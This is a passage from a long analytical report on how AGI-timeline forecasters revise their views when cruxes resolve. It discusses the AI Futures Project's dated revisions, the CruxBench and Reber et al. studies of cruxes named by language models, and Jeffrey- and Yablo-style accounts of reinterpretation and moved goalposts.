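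Other people learned less from the result than the effort spent on the bet would suggest. After the gold, one reader of the 2022 post wrote that they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement. Michael Vassar, a party to a similar bet, had raised this concern two years earlier. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (azsantosk, 2023), he asks how winning such bets can get people to actually update. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the world Christiano now describes is, apart from the timing, close to the one he might have described in 2016. On that reading, Christiano changed his dates but kept his view of how AI would develop.

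### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a superforecaster, have publicly revised their forecasts more often than almost anyone else. Their group published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The table gives the median dates they have published since then.

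| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | later than 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | later than 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Because the milestones differ, the only rows that can be compared directly are the second with the third, and the last two with each other.

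In November 2025, the forecasters added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which came out with the scenario, had already reported that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-authors' later still. That dated post answers the charge, which the scenario's title invites, that they have been quietly pushing their date back. Lifland told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so Kokotajlo's view had moved while they wrote.

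The authors moved later in 2025 mainly because their new forecasting model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Some of the shift may also be the ordinary drift of a median as time passes. In April 2026 they moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved about a year and a half earlier in three months.

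### What they had promised beforehand

The group came closest to stating cruxes in the scenario itself, which contained many dated, checkable numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these numbers with events and found that AI progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They described the exercise as an additional way of forecasting. At that pace, a year in the scenario would take about a year and a half, and the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid 2029.

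By the time of that grade, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding alone was late 2029. Progress was slower than the 2025 scenario but faster than the authors' current forecast, so a reader who remembered only the title would have wrongly expected the grade to push the forecast later.

The result depended on how the grades were averaged. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figure and revised it to 75% in July when more data came in.

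When a reader asked how much the 2026 data should narrow the group's uncertainty, an author at the AI Futures Project replied that they would probably become slightly more confident if timelines shortened or stayed the same, and might become less confident if timelines lengthened. In August 2026 the group reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence. This matches the earlier reply, but the reply gave no numbers, so it was easy to match.

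The authors gave others a way to measure how wrong their forecasts had been, but did not publish a list of specific events with the new date they would adopt if each one happened. They decided afterwards how much to revise their forecasts.

### Adding productivity and revenue to the time horizon

Until mid 2026, the group's model used METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies) and the leading AI company's revenue.

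They gave two reasons. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and perhaps no finite length would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the time horizon will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer greatly changes the predicted date. Uplift is easier to estimate for the point when AI does all the coding, but the time horizon has the advantage of being measurable.

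The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one, the gain from using AI, doubles at a constant rate:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which from August 2026 is about May 2028, close to the median he had published in April.

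The formula's inputs are uncertain. Staff at Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, and the corrected doubling time from these surveys is about 3.5 months. With those numbers, the formula gives nine months. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as a lower bound. With that uplift and his own doubling time, the formula gives 44 months. The same method can therefore put the Automated Coder anywhere from spring 2027 to spring 2030, depending on whether one trusts the staff reports or the lowest measurement.

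After the February grading, the blog Second Thoughts, an outside critic, pointed out that the choice of measure matters a great deal, since uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted while revenue had reached 80%. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since passed the prediction. So of the two measures the group added in August, uplift had recently been behind the prediction and revenue ahead of it. Part of the shortfall in uplift arose because the authors lowered their estimate of what uplift had been when the scenario began.

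The August revision looks mostly like better modelling rather than a change of test. Anybody can still choose the time horizon on the model's website and see what it implies. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him about the same date, so swapping one for another could not have moved his forecast far. The complaints about the old measure also don't favour an early or late date.

The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it seems. Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs before seeing the results. But the authors admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at results from the simple uplift model before he chose his inputs.

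Their handling of another failed prediction is less convincing. The scenario's largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, as measured by a survey. AI seemed much more prominent to the authors than the survey showed, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. A reader objected that people who work on AI meet an unusual sample of the public, and that the survey deserved more trust than their impressions. One author agreed that it did, for anybody who knew nothing else. He added that the measure should perhaps never have been part of a test of AI's speed. That is fair, but nobody had raised this when the prediction was written.

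The August update also changed the question slightly. Until then, only some authors had allowed for governments slowing AI down. The authors agreed that all later forecasts would assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible. For those who had allowed for delays, this change alone would bring the date forward.

### The November report

The largest revision came after METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though METR said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this to a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), which they estimated was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

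Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work by the end of that year at 35% to 65%. They name METR's report as the biggest single cause.

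They had not named the report as a crux, but their model simulates thousands of possible futures, so it implies a forecast change for any event it simulates. They could keep only the simulated futures in which the speed-up was about 1.7 and see when the milestone arrived. The median in those futures was February 2027. Kokotajlo's median in August had been the end of 2028, so the model implied a move of about 22 months. If he now expects the milestone in the middle of 2027, he has moved about 18 months, and the ratio of his actual move to the implied one is roughly 0.8. The ratio is imprecise because "at some point in 2027" would fit any value from about 0.5 to 1.

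The authors had good reason to stop short of February, because the model's dates became later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Growth since May was then slower than in most of the remaining futures. Their simpler calculations gave dates between July 2027 and mid 2028.

An event that a model gave less than 4% is also evidence against the model. Suppose Kokotajlo had been 90% sure that his model was about right, and that a rival model gave the speed-up a 40% chance. His odds on his own model would fall from 9 to 0.9, leaving him less than half sure of it. The group later looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusions. When a crux resolves in a way the forecaster thought very unlikely, the forecaster can't simply take a new date from the old model.

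The report also brought Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts together, which months of argument had not done. In August a reader noted that their forecasts had not drawn closer, though they work together and share a model, and asked which milestones would settle the difference. Neither published reply named one. One author called the situation somewhat concerning, and another said it was causing him increasing angst. Three months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the same milestone in the same year.

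### Too late or too fast

Other people who follow AI closely disagree about whether this response was sound. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the direction of the recent updates but writes that many of them feel like people "fixing their failure to update previously". He argues that forecasters should not have needed METR to confirm the acceleration, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing it for months. If he is right, an update ratio measured around the report would be too high, because it would include changes that forecasters should have made earlier. He also thinks some people are overreacting, and puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

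In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely. He had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but has become less comfortable with them. He argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that beats experts at everything, because progress in other fields may depend on data that AI has to collect there. He thinks METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about that step.

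This is right about the second step, but a forecast of superintelligence depends on both. Suppose a sceptic gives the first step a 20% chance by the end of 2027, and the second a 20% chance by then if the first happens, so their forecast for superintelligence is 4%. If the report raises their estimate for the first step to 60%, their forecast should rise to 12%. A believer who gives the second step 80% but otherwise agrees should go from 16% to 48%. The sceptic's increase is 8 percentage points against the believer's 32, but in log-odds it is 1.2 against 1.6. So in log-odds, a sceptic whose crux is untouched should still make most of the believer's update, unless they had already expected the research to be automated.

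The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel seems to have changed his forecast even though his best-known objection had not been resolved. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that for a year and a half he was one of the main people arguing that AI models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness. He still thinks so, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

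Forecasters have not all converged. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher known for longer timelines, at the end of November. Kokotajlo gave a probability of more than 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed on much more than he thought they would.

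### What a public record permits

Dated public statements let other people check a forecaster's reasons as well as the numbers. Kokotajlo wrote the forecast "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, and *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews it by type of claim. The technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. This difference suggests that his future technical cruxes deserve more trust than his political and cultural ones, and a survey that asked him only for an AGI date could not have found it.

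Forecasters sometimes also publish updates when the development they were watching for does not happen. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen reasonably strong arguments that AI would progress very fast in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he writes that this might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, which did not happen. The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical 210, but without a large jump. However, the eight-hour figure appears in the same post that reports it was not reached.

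In a piece Redwood Research published the following year, he reported an error in the other direction. He had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about twenty times as long. He called this a key place where he was wrong and changed his forecast towards faster progress.

These writers also acknowledge noise in their forecasts. Commenting on the April revision in *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Greenblatt placed his forecasts between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. He then looked at his numbers again, though nothing had happened in the meantime, and decided he was close to Lifland on both milestones. He remarked that his views were evidently not that stable on reflection. McCaslin and colleagues found the same instability when they surveyed superforecasters twice.

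Everyone in a survey gets the same question in the same words, while the milestones in the AI Futures Project's posts change from one post to the next. Unlike these records, a survey can also include people who don't think the crux matters. Most importantly, it includes answers from people whose views haven't changed. A blogger with nothing new to report usually writes nothing, so readers can't tell whether the blogger looked at the evidence and kept the same view or never looked at it.

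These forecasters may therefore be unusually willing to change their forecasts. Suppose half of all forecasters change their forecasts as much as they promised and half don't change them at all, so the true average update ratio is 0.5. If those who changed are three times as likely to publish a second forecast, the average in the public record will be 0.75. Any comparison limited to people who have published at least two AGI dates has this bias.

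Reputation may push forecasters the same way. Tetlock's experts had built careers on the theories they defended, whereas the AI Futures Project advertises its readiness to revise, and its readers would notice if it stopped revising. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores his own March 2025 forecasts as too slow, along with those of superforecasters, AI experts and company leaders. Admitting this does his reputation little harm, because nearly everyone made the same mistake and the admission supports his larger claim that AGI may be close.

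A fairer test would begin with a list of everyone who published a forecast and a crux before some date. A researcher could then write to all of them, including those who never wrote about it again. The olympiad bet would have been an easy place to start, since dozens of people argued over it under their own names in 2022, and several posted numerical forecasts.

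## Cruxes named by language models

Few of the AI cruxes that people have named in public have resolved. Language models can supply many more resolved cruxes, because a model can name one for each of several hundred questions that resolve within months. Two studies from autumn 2026 examined such cruxes. One measured how far opinion moved when a crux resolved, and the other tested whether the cruxes a model names in advance are the ones its forecasts later depend on. Both are indirect evidence about people, and neither asked a model for its forecast again after its crux resolved.

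### How far prices moved

The Louvre example comes from CruxBench, a benchmark that Dai and colleagues published in September 2026. They took 293 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Polymarket, a prediction market, leaving out sport, cryptocurrencies and weather. For each question they chose a window of up to 30 days and gave eight language models the same news articles, up to ten, from before the window opened. Each model then proposed one crux that should resolve inside the window. The models could not search the web, and every window fell after the training cutoff reported by their makers or after their release.

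Few of these cruxes had a market of their own, so another model searched the news to decide whether each had resolved yes or no, and when. People who checked a sample agreed with the model 93% of the time. Dai and colleagues then took the market price of the long-run question (here only months away) and compared its average over the 24 hours before the crux resolved with its average over the 24 hours after.

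They scored each change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in bits how far a new probability is from an old one. If the price was p before and p′ after:

KL = p′ · log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) · log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

Ruth said she would go from 20% to 40% if METR published a one-month time horizon. That move scores 0.4 × log₂(2) + 0.6 × log₂(0.75), or 0.151 bits. If the deadline passed without the result and her forecast fell to 15%, the move would score 0.012 bits. She gives the two outcomes chances of 20% and 80%, so the average is 0.040 bits, which equals the value of information calculated for her crux earlier.

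This property makes the benchmark possible even though nobody can see how the market would have moved if a crux had resolved the other way. If prices obey the averaging rule, the average score over many cruxes estimates their average value of information. Prices did obey it in these data, where the average price after resolution matched the average price before it at every price level. The fall in entropy has the same average, but it would count Ruth's jump from 20% to 40% as a loss, because 40% is closer to even odds.

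The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, equivalent to a move of about 7 percentage points on a question priced at 50%. A moment picked at random inside the window scored 0.007 (about 5 points), and the best moment chosen with hindsight scored 0.129 (about 21 points). The average price move was smaller, at 2.7 points around Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes and 1.9 points around a random moment. A few large moves account for much of the score because KL grows roughly with the square of the move.

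Nearly half of the best score therefore reflects price movement that would have occurred around any moment. If background news and the crux moved the price independently, their squared effects add, which leaves about 0.009 bits for the crux. Only two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, beat the random moment by more than chance would easily explain, and this comparison doesn't correct for testing eight models. The scores did correlate strongly with the models' general ability (0.90).

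### The same event under different criteria

The eight models proposed mostly similar-sounding cruxes for the question of whether any of the stolen Louvre jewels would be returned by the end of 2025.

| Crux, shortened | Proposed by | Resolved | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities announce an arrest or formal charges | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes, 25 October | 0.135 |
| Police identify or arrest a suspect | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, 25 October | 0.135 |
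| A suspect is arrested and charged | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes, four days later | 0.002 |
| Authorities recover a jewel | Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.0002 |
| A jewel appears on the public market | GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 0.0002 |

An automated comparison rated the second and third cruxes 0.92 out of 1 for similarity. But requiring an arrest "and" charges, instead of an arrest "or" charges, lowered the score by 98%, because the price had already jumped from 24% to 43% on the arrests.

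The choice of wording would distort an update ratio in the same way. Suppose a forecaster who agreed with the market had said that charges would move her from 24% to 43%. Measured from the day she named the crux, her ratio is 1. Near a price of 43%, a score of 0.002 corresponds to a move of just under three points, so a researcher who looked only at the days around the charges would find about a seventh of the 19 points she had predicted. If she had named the arrest as her crux, both methods would have given a ratio of about 1, even though her opinions would have been the same.

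The benchmark's other worked case concerns NewJeans, a South Korean pop group in a contract dispute with its label, ADOR. The question was whether the group would perform again in 2025. The announcement that its members would return came on 12 November, and the price jumped. Qwen3-235B's crux was whether ADOR would announce new group activities, and it scored 0.502 bits. Gemini 3.1 Pro's crux was whether ADOR, its parent company or the group would officially announce new public activities "such as a music release, fan event, or live performance". It resolved no at the end of the month and scored 0.0007.

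Llama 3.3 70B also scored 0.502, for asking whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans for 2025. This crux would have resolved yes even if they had said they would never perform again. The score depends only on when a crux resolved, so a crux can get full marks because its date coincided with important news, regardless of how useful its answer would be to a forecaster. Averaged over 293 questions, a single score of 0.502 bits adds 0.0017 to a model's score, almost the whole difference between the first-placed model (0.016) and the second (0.014).

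Among pairs of very similar cruxes that both set a numerical threshold, 84% set different thresholds. In nearly a quarter of all very similar pairs, one crux resolved yes and the other no.

The strongest crux of the 2023 project resembles DeepSeek's, since it resolves yes only if an evaluator finds three abilities together (self-replication, acquiring resources and evading shutdown). If evaluators establish these abilities one at a time, forecasters may change their forecasts mostly after the first or second, and a researcher who measures from shortly before the third will find little change. Separate cruxes for the three abilities would show which findings changed the forecasts, but each panelist would have to answer more questions.

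### What the score cannot show

Because each crux resolves only one way, Dai and colleagues report an average for each model and warn against treating a single crux's score as its value. Ruth's crux, for example, would score 0.151 after a yes and 0.012 after a no. The Louvre arrest may have been worth much less than 0.135 bits if everybody expected the arrest.

Other news reaches the market during the 48 hours, and the method attributes all of its effect to the crux. The comparison with a random moment corrects for this on average but not in any particular case. The market may also react before the 24-hour window opens or after it closes.

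Dai and colleagues also checked whether cruxes tended to resolve the same way as their main questions. Cruxes resolved yes in 32.4% of cases where the main question later resolved yes and in 29.5% of cases where it resolved no, a difference that could be due to chance. For the three strongest models, the difference was 11 or 12 percentage points. This check probably makes the cruxes look worse than they were, since it assumes a yes always favours the main event. For example, a yes to "will the group appeal against the court ruling?" would have made a NewJeans performance less likely.

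A better test of the answers used three other models as forecasters. Each forecast the main question from the news articles, then forecast it again after being told how one crux would resolve. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176 (always forecasting 50% would score 0.25). GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less than their third place would suggest. Many of its cruxes that coincided with big price moves were about announcements or stated intentions, which are weaker evidence of what will happen than actions are.

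These second forecasts are conditional forecasts, but the benchmark does not compare them with the market's move. Nobody asked the models that proposed the cruxes how far each answer would move their own forecasts, so the data contain no implied change for any crux. Even if they did, dividing the market's move by a model's implied change would test whether the model could predict the market, whereas an update ratio has to compare a forecaster with itself.

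### Whether models foresee their own disagreements

Reber and colleagues (October 2026) studied whether a model could list beforehand the cruxes in its own forecasts. They define cruxes as the questions that the model answers differently across repeated forecasts of the same event.

The main test used 59 games in the 2026 US college basketball tournament. One model wrote three scouting reports on each team, and another, GPT-5.4 nano, forecast every game nine times, reading a different pair of reports each time. GPT-5.4 nano also read all six reports for each game and predicted the cruxes without seeing any forecast. It then compared the nine forecasts two at a time and listed the factual questions on which each pair disagreed.

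For each game, the researchers drew 25 predicted cruxes and 25 discovered ones, and a program grouped cruxes that the same evidence would settle. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists. A low overlap means little by itself, because many cruxes match no others, and a group of one can't contain cruxes from both lists. The researchers therefore kept the groups the same, shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered" among the cruxes, and calculated the overlap again.

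Shuffled labels can easily produce more overlap than the real labels. For example, two predicted and two discovered cruxes might form two groups of two. After a shuffle, a group contains one of each kind two times in three, so the expected overlap is 67%. If the two predicted cruxes share one group and the two discovered cruxes share the other, the real overlap is zero. Overlap below the shuffled level means that the cruxes within each list resemble one another more than they resemble those in the other list.

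In the basketball games, the overlap was 13.4%, compared with 39.2% after shuffling, and 55 of the 59 games fell below their own shuffled figure. For 15 Metaculus events, where different models did the forecasting and the predicting, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. Two random halves of the discovered cruxes overlapped 3.4 times as much as the two lists did, so the low overlap was not simply due to variety among the discovered cruxes.

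Taking the cruxes from one finished forecast worked better than asking for them in advance. With this method, the overlap was 18.8% for basketball, compared with 25.1% when shuffled, and 48.5% for Metaculus, compared with 44.0% when shuffled. The Metaculus difference could be due to chance.

For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would decide the game, and one discovered crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers against Arizona State on 7 March. Only the predicted one is a crux in this report's sense, because the other is about a game that had already been played.

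### What else could explain the mismatch

The turnover question also suggests that the design may have produced part of the result. Forecasts based on different scouting reports can disagree about a fact that only one report contains. For a model given all the reports, that fact is not in doubt, so there is no reason to name it as a crux. On Metaculus, the predicting model instead had less information than the forecasting model, which searched the web. The predicting model saw only the question text, so it could not have predicted, for instance, which bankruptcy statistics the searches would find.

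Predicted cruxes were also vaguer. Only 32% stated a value, such as a team's turnover rate, compared with 91% of discovered cruxes. When the researchers asked for specific cruxes, 97% stated a value, but the overlap stayed at about 17%. The gap between the overlap and the higher shuffled figure narrowed from 24.7 points to 16.4 only because specific cruxes form smaller groups, which lowers the shuffled figure. Vagueness therefore does not explain the remaining gap.

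The measurement depends on other models too. Using a different model to list the disagreements changed the gap by about 11 points. The program that grouped the cruxes was tuned to agree with a language model's judgment. Only three of the matching pairs in that trial joined a predicted crux to a discovered one, which is too few to show how well the program handles the matches that decide the result. The measurement also counts every crux equally, though Reber and colleagues note that the missed ones might barely affect the forecast, in which case missing them would matter little.

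Poor self-knowledge is also a weak explanation. If models were particularly bad at understanding themselves, they should have predicted the cruxes of another model's forecasts better than those of their own. Across combinations of models, they did only about one point better on their own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found something similar when models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with their actual behaviour, even when they saw the exact test questions. Given a record of a model's past behaviour, an outside model predicted better than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19). The basketball result more likely arose because a list of what should matter, written from the evidence, differs from a list of what forecasts happened to disagree about, whoever writes it.

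### Whether models revise on news

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested whether models revise their forecasts suitably when news arrives. Their dataset, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item, and the same question can appear in several pairs. Six small open models made a forecast, read the news and forecast again, and the researchers compared each change with the change in the human crowd's forecast. The models matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) only 22% to 35% of the time, and their changes were too small. When asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best model was right 49% of the time, so some of the failure comes from turning a judgment into a number. The models answered on a ten-point scale and the test counted any change as a move, so a model that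 stayed at 6 was marked wrong if the crowd rose by one percentage point. But a second method, which ignored model changes under five percentage points, gave nearly the same results. The crowd is also an imperfect standard, since it may have been reacting to other news.

Larger models do respond to news. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, had 12 models research 230 Polymarket events at several past dates, using only news published by then. Between the opening and closing thirds of an event, the models' average Brier score improved from 0.670 to 0.606, with the largest gains when the most new evidence had appeared. The market improved from 0.597 to 0.438, so the models gained about 40% as much, though traders may have had information missing from the news archive. Models can underreact or overreact to new information. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), Qwen3-80B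 kept its estimate of US inflation in March at 2.6% to 2.7% while energy prices pushed the true figure to 3.3%. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), a smaller model from the same family overreacted to the latest value when forecasting series of numbers.

### How far this carries over to people

The effect of resolution criteria carries over almost completely to cruxes named by language models, because it depends on how the researcher measures the change, not on who named the crux. Panelists who choose an "and" where they could have chosen an "or" will also look as though they did not move. The random moment is worth borrowing too. A follow-up with AI forecasters could report how far the panel's forecasts move over an ordinary period of the same length, so readers can see how much of the change around a crux is unusual.

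The size of the market's moves is a poor guide to how far forecasters in the AI-risk projects will move. A price combines many traders' views, and it can respond within hours because some of them are watching. One forecaster who answers a survey every few months will move in larger and less regular steps. The benchmark's cruxes also resolved within a month, whereas most of those in the AI-risk projects take years.

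Reber and colleagues' result is only a reason to be suspicious of people's cruxes. Nobody can make a person forecast the same question nine times from scratch. In the closest human evidence, McCaslin and colleagues found that superforecasters' ratings of their near-term cruxes hardly agreed from one survey to the next. This shows that the ratings were unstable, but not that the forecasters had named the wrong questions. Panelists also have time to argue and look things up, and the 2023 participants found their best crux only after weeks of doing so.

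Language models do make it possible to run the missing check in a way that isn't possible with a human panel. A researcher could ask a model for p, q, p(yes) and p(no) on a dated question, then start a fresh copy, give it the news up to the day after the crux resolved, and ask for p again. The fresh copy has no memory of the earlier answer, so it can't repeat that number for consistency. Another copy could read the same news with every mention of the crux removed, which would separate the effect of the crux from that of the other news. One of the stronger models in Ye and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5, cost $5.85 per forecast without a notebook of earlier findings. At that price, three forecasts on each of 293 questions would cost about $5,000, and repeating them to average out the noise would multiply the cost. The questions would have to concern events after the model's training data ended,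 since otherwise the data might include the outcomes.

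## Why forecasts do not move as stated

An update ratio compares how far a forecaster moved with how far she said she would, but it does not explain the difference. Seven explanations cover the gaps in the cases so far. She may have reinterpreted the event, changed her criteria afterward, or named a crux that her forecast never depended on. She may have failed to imagine the event beforehand, or changed her forecast before the crux resolved. Other news may have moved her forecast the opposite way, and if her probabilities are tiny, the gap may be mostly noise. Only some of these are faults, and several can affect the same forecast.

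### Learning how something came true

A forecaster who reinterprets accepts that the crux resolved but now thinks the event means something different from what she had supposed. This can look like an excuse, as it often did with Tetlock's experts, but sometimes it is correct. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo, 2026) offers an account of when it is. The paper is about how people should revise beliefs in general, not about forecasting, but its argument fits cruxes well.

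Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and you learn that at least one landed heads. The probability that both did depends on how you learned this. If the coins land behind a curtain and somebody holds up a sign saying that they didn't both land tails, three equally likely cases remain (both heads, only Al's, only Betty's), so the probability is 1/3. If you instead see one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, while the other is still in the air behind a curtain, the hidden coin has an even chance of heads, so the probability is 1/2. In a third case, you see a heads-up coin, the curtain closes and reopens, and you again see a heads-up coin. If you think it equally likely that you saw one coin twice or each coin once, the probability is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/4.

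Conditioning on the bare fact that at least one coin landed heads always gives 1/3. It keeps the relative probabilities of the different ways in which the fact could be true, so nothing you notice about how it came true can change the answer. Yablo builds on a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey that lets those probabilities change. Applied to a crux that resolves yes, Jeffrey's rule is:

new forecast = Σ (new probability that the yes came about in way i) × (old forecast supposing way i)

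When a trial made Nadia, the invented biosecurity expert, less confident that AI could help novices in practice, she followed this rule and lowered her estimate of the risk. Yablo's own version assigns the probabilities to what the learner may have witnessed (Al's coin, Betty's coin or both), because an observer can judge that directly.

The usual reply is that the ordinary rule gives the right answers if you condition on everything you learned, including how you learned it. Yablo responds that the full description would be hopelessly complex, and that nobody could say in advance what it implied. Ruth, likewise, could not have listed every way METR might come to publish a one-month time horizon, let alone given a forecast for each. Whichever theory is right, her 40% was for a yes in general, and she will learn of a yes that came about in a particular way.

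Even the wording of an announcement can affect a forecast. In an example Yablo takes from the philosopher Stephan Krämer, a doctor tells you that your ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken. This is true in the same circumstances as "sprained", but Yablo argues that it should make you think a break more likely, because the doctor may have seen signs of one. Similarly, if an evaluator reports that a model "passed, or passed with the answers in its training data", the report is logically equivalent to "passed", but it gives a forecaster a reason to discount the result.

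Jeffrey's rule also limits reinterpretation. Ruth's p(yes) is an average over the ways a yes could come about, so if some ways would leave her below 40%, others must take her above it. A forecaster who reinterprets honestly will therefore sometimes move further than she said she would. If a panel keeps deciding, across unrelated cruxes, that a yes means less than it expected, the panel is making excuses or its original numbers were too high.

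The olympiad bet is the best AI example of a reasonable reinterpretation. Christiano had pictured a theorem-proving program winning gold, and a gold won by language models was weaker evidence for a hard takeoff. His reading is credible because he published it before the contest. James, the sceptic who foresaw a "Yes, but only barely" on the 2023 project's evaluator question, would be credible for the same reason if the question resolves that way and he hardly changes his forecast.

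Tetlock describes a less defensible case in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*. Many American conservatives agreed with Jeane Kirkpatrick, Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, that the Soviet system would reproduce itself indefinitely. When Gorbachev transformed it, they said that American pressure had forced the change. That may be true, but it contradicts their earlier claim, so even if they adopted the new explanation, they should have become much less confident in the old theory.

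### Changing the test

A forecaster moves the goalposts when AI meets the agreed test and she then replaces it with a harder or different one. She may agree about what happened and what it means, but she says that a different event now counts instead. When a crux resolves no, she can do the equivalent by extending the deadline, as Tetlock's experts did when they said that only their timing was off. A substitute crux that appears only after an unwelcome result is the sign of moved goalposts.

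Nobody appears to have documented an AI forecaster dropping a numerical crux in favor of a new measure. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update added two new measures of progress, and each author published the weight he gave to each of the three methods. But in the same update, Lifland and colleagues also regraded the old *AI 2027* predictions and put actual progress at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so readers can see how the change of measure affected the result.

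Replacing a test is reasonable when the test turns out to be broken, for example because developers trained a model on its questions. One way to judge whether a replacement is reasonable is to ask if the forecaster would have lowered her forecast had AI failed the original test. If so, she can't dismiss that test as meaningless after AI passes it.

Even a legitimate replacement test rarely justifies leaving a forecast unchanged, because a model that passes an easy test is more likely to pass a hard one. Suppose Ruth decides that her real test is a harder one, and that she would forecast 40% if AI passes it and 15% if it does not. If a pass on the easier test raises the chance of a pass on the harder one from 20% to 50%, her forecast should already rise from 20% to 27.5%, an update ratio of 0.42.

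### Cruxes that carry no weight

Some forecasters name a crux because an interviewer asked for one, because it was easy to state, or because people with their views usually mention it. If their long-run forecast rests on something else, it will hardly move whichever way the crux resolves, and it may move a lot while the crux is still open. Dwarkesh Patel, for example, came to expect superintelligence by 2030 while his best-known objection still stood. Either that objection mattered less to his forecast than it seemed to, or something else outweighed it.

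The best evidence that stated cruxes can miss what forecasts depend on comes from language models. Reber and colleagues compared the cruxes a model named in advance with the ones its forecasts later disagreed on, and found that they matched less often than they would have with shuffled labels. One reason may be that a forecast depends on many things. Nine forecasts of one basketball game typically produced 28 distinct cruxes, and each extra forecast added three or four more. If a person's forecast depends on that many things, no single one would change their mind, and a survey that asks for one crux will get a misleading answer.

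However, the test that Reber and colleagues use can miss load-bearing cruxes. In their example, a model forecasts whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy. The model may say in advance that Frontier's cash matters. If all its forecasts then take the same view of the cash, they don't count it as a crux. But news that the cash had run out would surely change all of those forecasts, so the cash is load-bearing.

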